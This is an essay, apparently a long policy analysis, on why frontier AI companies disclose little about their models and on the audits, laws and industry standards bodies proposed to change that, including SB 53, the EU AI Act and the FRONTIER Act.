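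People disagree about whether the AI race has this structure. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses it to model competition to build AI as capable as people, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison. The answer depends largely on the payoffs. If customers would desert a company that refused alone, reducing its payoff from 4 to 2.5, each company would accept as long as it expected the other to. Each would need some assurance that the other would accept, but nobody would have to punish refusal.

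Repetition can help too. If both companies accept every year, each gets 3 a year. A company that refuses gets 4 once, but if the other then refuses as well, it gets 2 a year from then on, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later year. If a company values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as the gain whenever δ is at least one half. Most companies value next year more than that, but a company that expects somebody to win the race within a year or two might not.

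More detailed models give different results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market firms will race even though winning has a negative expected value for them, and that ways of committing themselves can sometimes help. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release products too early when being first is a big advantage, but may also wait and let rivals discover the problems. Nobody has measured the real payoffs. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index without waiting for other companies.

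### Trade secrets

Companies often argue that disclosure would let competitors copy work they haven't paid for. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that this can happen but think companies claim it far too often. In their view, secrecy benefits society only if a company couldn't otherwise recover what it spent. Companies often can recover it without secrecy, because they have a head start, a patent, or a government customer who paid for the development.

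Trade secret law also limits protection by letting competitors take a product apart to see how it works, or invent the same thing themselves, so most secrets don't last. But a bank runs its scoring system internally, so nobody can buy a copy and take it apart. Cofone and Strandburg point out that secrecy could then last far longer than the innovation justifies. That secrecy can hide bias or shoddy work as easily as a good idea.

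One proposal is for companies to start by disclosing information that is useless to a competitor, such as how often a system makes mistakes and which groups of people those mistakes harm. If the errors look suspicious, the company would have to explain them and perhaps disclose more. It could show the sensitive parts only to a regulator or auditor.

Cofone and Strandburg mostly discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. Their argument is weaker for the training methods of a frontier model, where the investment is enormous and a single sentence might reveal a valuable idea.

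The trade secrets argument is much less convincing when companies use it against independent audits. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. The fear of leaks justifies strict contracts but not excluding evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic now give some evaluators access, though they still redact what the evaluators publish.

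### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a number that frontier developers usually keep secret. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before the company teaches it to follow instructions. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability for each next token. For a text of *N* tokens, the score is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

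where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and one that was always certain and right would score 0.

OpenAI reported this score for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. People who worry about the pace of AI development have good reason to want such a figure.

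Announcing the release in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this commercial disadvantage. OpenAI hopes that companies will use the measure to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI. Sam Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

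Outsiders welcomed OpenAI's disclosure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it "great and rare transparency". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI and called on Anthropic, Google and other AI companies to publish their own figures.

The release shows that a company can publish a closely held result without publishing its methods. Competitors now know how fast OpenAI has improved, and that an unreleased model is even better, but not how OpenAI did it. The result itself may have been less secret than it looks. gw (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* that the jump matches what people in the field already understood, namely that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

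OpenAI's release of the figures does not show that trade secrecy was only ever an excuse. On Mowshowitz's reading of them, pre-training barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI released the series only after its newer models had pulled well ahead. Disclosure theory would predict that a company publishes when the news is good. But the release also exposed the years of little progress. It also gave competitors information before any of them had promised anything in return, which the prisoner's dilemma would not predict.

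Outsiders can't check the figures either, because the test text is OpenAI's private code. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. The measure also doesn't cover anything that happens after pre-training, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so comparing them fairly would take some work.

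### Lawsuits

Companies have an obvious motive to keep quiet about their training data, because disclosing it could expose them to copyright claims. In 2025, as Wan and colleagues note, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit authors had brought over pirated copies of their books. If naming one more source raised a company's chance of such a bill by one percentage point, its expected cost would rise by $15 million, and the disclosure might not attract any customers.

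Fear of lawsuits helps explain why companies are silent about their training data, but it is a weak reason to let them stay silent. A company that acted lawfully may reasonably want to avoid years of expensive argument, because courts have not settled every question about training on copyrighted work, and even a company that wins has to pay its lawyers. But secrecy works equally well for a company that broke the law, which can use it to avoid paying money it owes to somebody else.

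Fear of liability can also discourage companies from disclosing safety information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes participants' worry that a developer that disclosed a danger before it had a fix might be sued over it, while one that kept quiet would be safer, at least for a while. The participants suggested a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report early. Such a rule would need careful drafting, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid paying for harm just by disclosing it first.

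Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. Although the threat of being sued by authors whose books it copied gives Anthropic a reason to say less, the company now has public shareholders who could sue it for hiding bad news.

### Security

Some information would help attackers, such as the layout of a company's servers or an unfixed flaw in someone's software. Companies shouldn't publish these details, and hardly anyone asks them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts security among the legitimate reasons for limiting what companies say about training data.

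But companies can usually separate the dangerous details from the rest. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos Preview could do, but sent the details of unfixed vulnerabilities privately to the people who could fix them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that secrecy will not keep AI systems safe, and that responsible disclosure of flaws can make them safer. This has long been the usual view in computer security, though a flaw in a model can be much harder to fix than one in ordinary software.

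A related argument is that people will game a system if they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a serious danger only when four things are true:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure.
- People can change the thing it measures.
- Changing it is cheap.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving.

A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents by looking for certain words passes all four tests, since an attacker who knew the words could easily choose others. The company should keep the list secret, but it could publish how often the filter misses a dangerous question. The public could then judge how good the filter is without attackers learning which words to avoid.

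### Cost and delay

Cost is a poor reason for the largest companies to disclose less than they could. Anthropic's commitments for the year after its flotation come to about $135,000 a minute. Even at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, a basic audit would cost less than five minutes of those commitments.

The expense of disclosure is a bigger burden for smaller companies, but Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google, came second and third in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores largely reflect how much effort a company puts in.

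Delay is a more serious worry. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and was already publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later. If OpenAI had waited for a similar investigation before each release, competitors could have released better models in the meantime, and the findings might have described a model customers no longer used.

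This is a good argument against making every release wait for a deep audit, but not against publishing what the company already knows. OpenAI doesn't have to investigate where it got its training data. And an evaluator who works inside a company all year can start long before the release date.

### Missing standards and scarce evaluators

A company that wants to be open may not know what to publish. Companies have no agreed definition of an incident, for example, so one that counts every minor mishap can't expect its competitors to do the same.

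Standards for AI are difficult to write because AI can change a great deal in months, while official standards tend to take years to revise. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, because companies learn to meet the letter of the test. Loose standards let a company shop around for an auditor who will interpret them generously.

The lack of standards is an obstacle to audits, because auditors need criteria to judge a company against, but it is a much weaker reason for not disclosing information. A company can publish its own definition of an incident along with its count, and readers can decide whether the definition is sensible. The transparency index has also described since 2023 what adequate disclosure would include, and companies can use it as a list of what to publish.

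There are also too few people qualified to audit AI companies. A thorough audit might need experts in machine learning, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and the companies hire many of the best. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the skills and would probably welcome the income. They also point out that auditors earn little compared with the sums at stake. An auditor whose honest report reduced a company's value by billions might face a ruinous lawsuit, so she might reasonably refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful.

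Even qualified evaluators may not satisfy everyone. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics in the industry consider METR too close to Anthropic for competitors to accept it. Some people with connections in Washington were thinking of starting their own evaluators. Others distrust the whole project. White House adviser David Sacks has called it an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies would use oversight to preserve their lead.

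The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that already has evaluators in its offices could meet a rule requiring them more easily than a newcomer could. But companies are partly responsible for the shortage of auditors, because few people will train for years to audit frontier models if they can work only when a company invites them.

### Weak demand

Customers are mostly willing to buy from secretive companies. If they weren't, these obstacles would matter less. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that were in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

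The theory of disclosure helps explain why companies that sell to businesses are more open than those that sell to consumers. Suppose only a share *s* of buyers pay any attention to what companies disclose, and the rest value every company at 50. A company that proves its score then gains only with the attentive buyers, but it still pays the full cost. At the threshold,

*s* × *T* − *c* = *s* × *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*/*s*

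In the survey by Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 73% of people who build products with AI had heard of or used system cards, compared with 29% of ordinary users. If these were the shares of attentive buyers and disclosure cost 10, a company would stay silent below a score of 27 when selling to builders and below 69 when selling to ordinary users. The exact thresholds mean little, because the cost is invented and some people who have heard of system cards may not read them. But when few buyers are attentive, even a small cost is enough to keep most companies silent.

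Some AI companies hardly have customers to please. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling products a priority.

Investors could press for disclosure instead, and some have tried, but some companies have ignored them. Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, the same month that METR published an assessment with most of the best evidence redacted. Fewer redactions might have raised the share price, but the company found plenty of buyers anyway.

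Insurers may eventually do better, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer that covered damage caused by AI would want to know how well a company controls its models, and could charge more if the company wouldn't say. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude such damage from their policies, while others are unclear about whether they cover it. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that insurance suits the most uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers can estimate a risk from records of past losses, which exist for common errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund, but not for AI catastrophes.

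### Which obstacles have the best evidence

These explanations differ in how much of the secrecy they can account for. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effects on society. Copyright can explain only the secrecy about data. Trade secrets can also explain why companies withhold information about computing power, and perhaps about use, since competitors could learn from it what customers want. They don't explain why companies disclose so little about effects on society. Weak demand for disclosure could explain the secrecy in all four areas, as well as the difference between companies that sell to businesses and those that sell to consumers.

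Many companies published the training-data summaries required by the EU only around the date when fines became possible, so neither the expense nor inexperience with the form had been stopping them. The summaries still left out the websites the companies had crawled, which is the detail a copyright lawyer would most like to have.

| Rank | Obstacle | Best evidence that it matters | Main reason for doubt |
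|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak demand | Companies that sell to businesses disclose much more | Few companies, which also differ in other ways |
| 2 | Lawsuits | A $1.5 billion settlement; crawled websites still unnamed | Explains silence about data, but not about much else |
| 3 | Trade secrets | Companies react quickly to signs of a rival's progress | Confidential audits would avoid most of the harm |
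| 4 | Scarce evaluators | Few teams can do deep audits, and critics dispute their independence | Companies could publish a lot without any evaluator |
| 5 | Missing standards | No agreed definition of an incident or a rigorous audit | Companies can publish their own definitions |
| 6 | Security | Some details would clearly help attackers | Companies can usually leave those details out |
| 7 | Cost and delay | A deep audit can outlast the model it examines | The money is trivial for the largest companies |

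Lawsuits and trade secrets could easily be ranked the other way round as reasons for not disclosing. Companies rarely explain why they left a particular field blank, and a list of websites used for training could interest a competitor as well as a lawyer.

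## Rules that bind every company: industry standards and law

A rule that bound every company would remove some of these obstacles. No company would have to wait for a competitor to disclose first, companies would share one definition of an incident, and auditors would have steady work. But companies might file documents that satisfy the wording of the rule and tell readers very little.

### The standards body that three companies want

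In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, and thought industry should pay most of the cost. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies had started talking before Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown that month.

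FINRA is a private body, but the law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join it. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. They have not said how it would enforce these standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed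 creating their own standards body*). The companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the authority by early 2027.

According to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planners had also not decided who could join, or whether the body would run its own tests alongside the Commerce Department's testing centre. Their list of possible scientific advisers, not all of whom they had approached, included Beth Barnes, chief executive of METR. METR is an evaluator, so if she accepted, she would be advising the body that certifies evaluators.

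There is a good case for self-regulation. The people who build these models know a lot about how they fail, and a private body could revise an outdated test in weeks. It could also agree on what counts as an incident without waiting for Congress.

But a company that fails a test could leave, and it would have the strongest reason to do so when the test had found something serious. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to be required to fix the faults that testers find, and warns that testing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

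Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian competitor Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to 李, the planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first evaluations, but could apply the standards to them later. Those developers might then have no say in rules they later have to follow.

The standards could still be useful, because a legislature could adopt them. Until one does, the comparison with FINRA is too generous.

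### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York already have laws on frontier models. As of early December 2026, New York's has not yet taken effect.

| | Main duties | Who must comply | Start date | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for the most powerful models also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Companies that put such a model on the EU market; the extra duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations of training | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
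| EU code of practice | Detailed ways to meet those duties, including a safety framework and, usually, outside evaluation | Companies that choose to sign | Published July 2025 | The AI Office | None of its own, but the Act still applies |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
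| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with 72 hours to report an incident | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. California's maximum fine would cover less than eight minutes of Anthropic's financial commitments for the year after its IPO. The EU could fine a company €1.2 billion if its worldwide turnover were €40 billion.

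The EU's code of practice helps with the lack of standards by setting out in detail what a framework or an incident report should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does. The code also allows for the shortage of evaluators: a signatory may release its model without an outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. This exception is realistic, but a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

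California's lawmakers took a different approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains. The state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. *Trust but Verify* argues that this evidence will help lawmakers write better rules later, and that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Some of the people behind the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested.

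SB 53 makes voluntary safety frameworks partly binding by requiring large developers to publish and follow them. But each developer chooses most of its framework's content and can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still find it.

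### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The law had been in force for about five weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. *Fortune* reported the accusation in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

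OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said its framework was ambiguously worded and it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but had no definitive test for it.

OpenAI may have been describing its intentions accurately, but it was interpreting a rule it had written, after being accused of breaking it. The state does not appear to have fined the company over the release. To do so, it would have had to prove what an ambiguous sentence required. A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to write vague ones, unless the law also sets a minimum for what they must contain.

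### New York City's missing audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, so its law offers more evidence about compliance. An employer that screens applicants with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

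The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posted nothing might have no such tool, might have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". The same difficulty arises in Dye's model of disclosure, where companies with bad evidence can hide among those with none.

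The published results suggest that some employers were hiding in this way. An audit compares each group's selection rate with that of the group the tool selects most often. If the tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 had a good reason not to post it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit, though the high published ratios may also mean that hiring tools are mostly fair.

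The fines look small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. But each day counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 250 working days could owe as much as

$500 + 249 × $1,500 = $374,000

If an audit costs $20,000, ignoring the law saves money only when the chance of paying the $374,000 fine is below about 5%.

The real chance was probably much lower than that. The city relied mainly on complaints, and New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received two in two years. The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to complain, so a regulator has to look for violations itself.

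### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York City's first mistake, which was to let companies quietly decide that they were exempt. The European Commission names the platforms and search engines that the strictest rules cover, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the rules, including those on illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The company then has a month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not acting.

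The platforms published their first audits in late 2024. Auditors typically found that a platform met most of its obligations but failed some. Under the Commission's rules for audits, one failure makes the overall opinion negative, so several mostly compliant platforms failed overall. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform behaves, and readers have to work through hundreds of pages to find out what went wrong.

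The audits also had weaknesses that should worry anyone planning similar audits for AI. The platforms chose their auditors, mostly big accounting firms. Some auditors applied the platform's own definitions of words in the law such as "timely" or "diligent". It is also much easier to check whether a company has written a risk assessment than whether the assessment is any good.

Still, the law produced far more than New York City's did. Platforms had to open their internal processes to outsiders and publish failures they would probably have kept private. But the first fine under the Act followed the Commission's own investigation of X, which it opened in December 2023, before any of the audits came out. Two years later, it fined the company €120 million over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

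The EU's training-data summaries for AI models have followed much the same pattern. Deadlines and penalties can fairly reliably get companies to produce documents, but the documents will be informative only if somebody reads them, rejects the bad ones and has the power to demand better.

### Attempts to override state law

Congress could replace state AI laws with a weaker national law, or block them without replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a later draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have overridden some state AI laws.

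The next serious attempt came in June 2026, when Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have blocked certain state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, strongly opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

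Companies have a fair argument for a single national law, because fifty different state definitions of an incident would waste time without making anyone safer. But when Congress is slow to act, states are the only American governments passing binding rules. If Congress overrode state laws before passing a strong federal one, it would leave a gap. State laws are also more consistent than critics suggest, since New York and Illinois have followed California's example.

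### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan reworked their draft over seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell a new official in the Commerce Department about critical incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.

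The biggest companies, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending, would each have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO. The IVO could see the company's unredacted records at any time and would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for defying a suspension.

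This would fix several faults of earlier arrangements. Evaluators would no longer need a company's invitation, and the company could not deny them documents. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would become a daily maximum, and the findings would go to someone with the power to act on them.

The bill's definition of adequate safeguards, which must ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", is much less convincing. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage exceeds the benefits only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, so a model with a 4% chance would pass, which many people would find alarming. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to settle a disagreement between an IVO that estimates 1% and passes the model and another that estimates 10%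 and fails it.

The company would also choose its IVO, as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors. The IVO would have a licence to lose as well as a client, and the bill requires Congress's auditors to report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. But a company could still look for the most optimistic IVO unless the government assigned them.

Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal so far for the risks of frontier AI, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects competing IVOs to improve their methods faster than a legislature could. That could happen if the government rewards accuracy, but otherwise IVOs may compete by offering lower prices and more leniency.

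Others gave it more qualified support. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, told Capitol Releases that the bill was the strongest safety proposal to date but needed improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September OpenAI backed parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

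As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that neither the revised version nor two rival bills would override stronger state laws.

### The rival bills

| Bill | Who would assess the models | Government's power over a model | Effect on state laws |
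|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models; sets no binding safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve advanced models before release | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a release | Keeps stronger ones |
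| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Overrides some, though Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would work for the state, so it comes closest to the way regulators supervise large banks. It would cover internal use as well as public release, and let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, a long wait given how quickly companies replace their models.

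Anthropic circulated its AI safety bill privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

The court requirement could help prevent abuse, since a government that could block any model on its own authority might use that power against a company it disliked or to help one it liked. But a judge would need evidence of imminent catastrophe, and for a new kind of danger that evidence might arrive too late. The original FRONTIER Act offers a better compromise. The Secretary could act first, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the company could challenge it at a hearing where the government had to justify the order.

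None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again.

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. But its demands have become firmer. The Accord that six companies signed in September gave no date for hiring an outside auditor. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has now set a deadline of 31 December.

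### Do big companies want rules that hurt small ones?

Critics of these proposals suspect that the leading companies support regulation because it would burden their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that an industry often wants regulation because it can shape the rules to its own advantage, for example by keeping new firms out.

The suspicion has some support, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A basic audit might cost $600,000 whatever the company's size. That is 0.012% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 1.2% for one that takes in $50 million. Stanciuc also warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

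The usual reply is that the rules leave small companies alone. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". This is mostly right. A company with $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A $600,000 audit would equal 0.06% of that spending, which is too little to keep anyone out of the market.

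The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act may exempt too many companies. A laboratory that spent billions on a dangerous model but sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties in both. Safe Superintelligence might be one such company. Lawmakers could close this gap by basing the thresholds on spending alone.

Regulatory capture alone does not explain the companies' record. Zuckerberg lobbied against the standards body, which Meta should have wanted if regulation helped every big company. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but later pushed to toughen it. In September it backed four more California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors, and the governor signed two of them. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states create a national baseline for Congress to adopt later. However, its president, Greg Brockman, personally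 helped to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

The charge of capture is more persuasive when it concerns who writes the rules. A large company could gain an advantage over small ones, even those that can afford the audits, by helping to decide which tests count, who may conduct them and when a model is too dangerous to publish. For example, a rule that models must run only on the developer's own monitored servers might make sense for safety, but it would also ban the open models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Gomez made this point about the rules when he said the dispute was over "who writes them". The three companies could answer him by giving smaller developers and independent researchers votes in the new standards body, and by letting somebody else choose its head.
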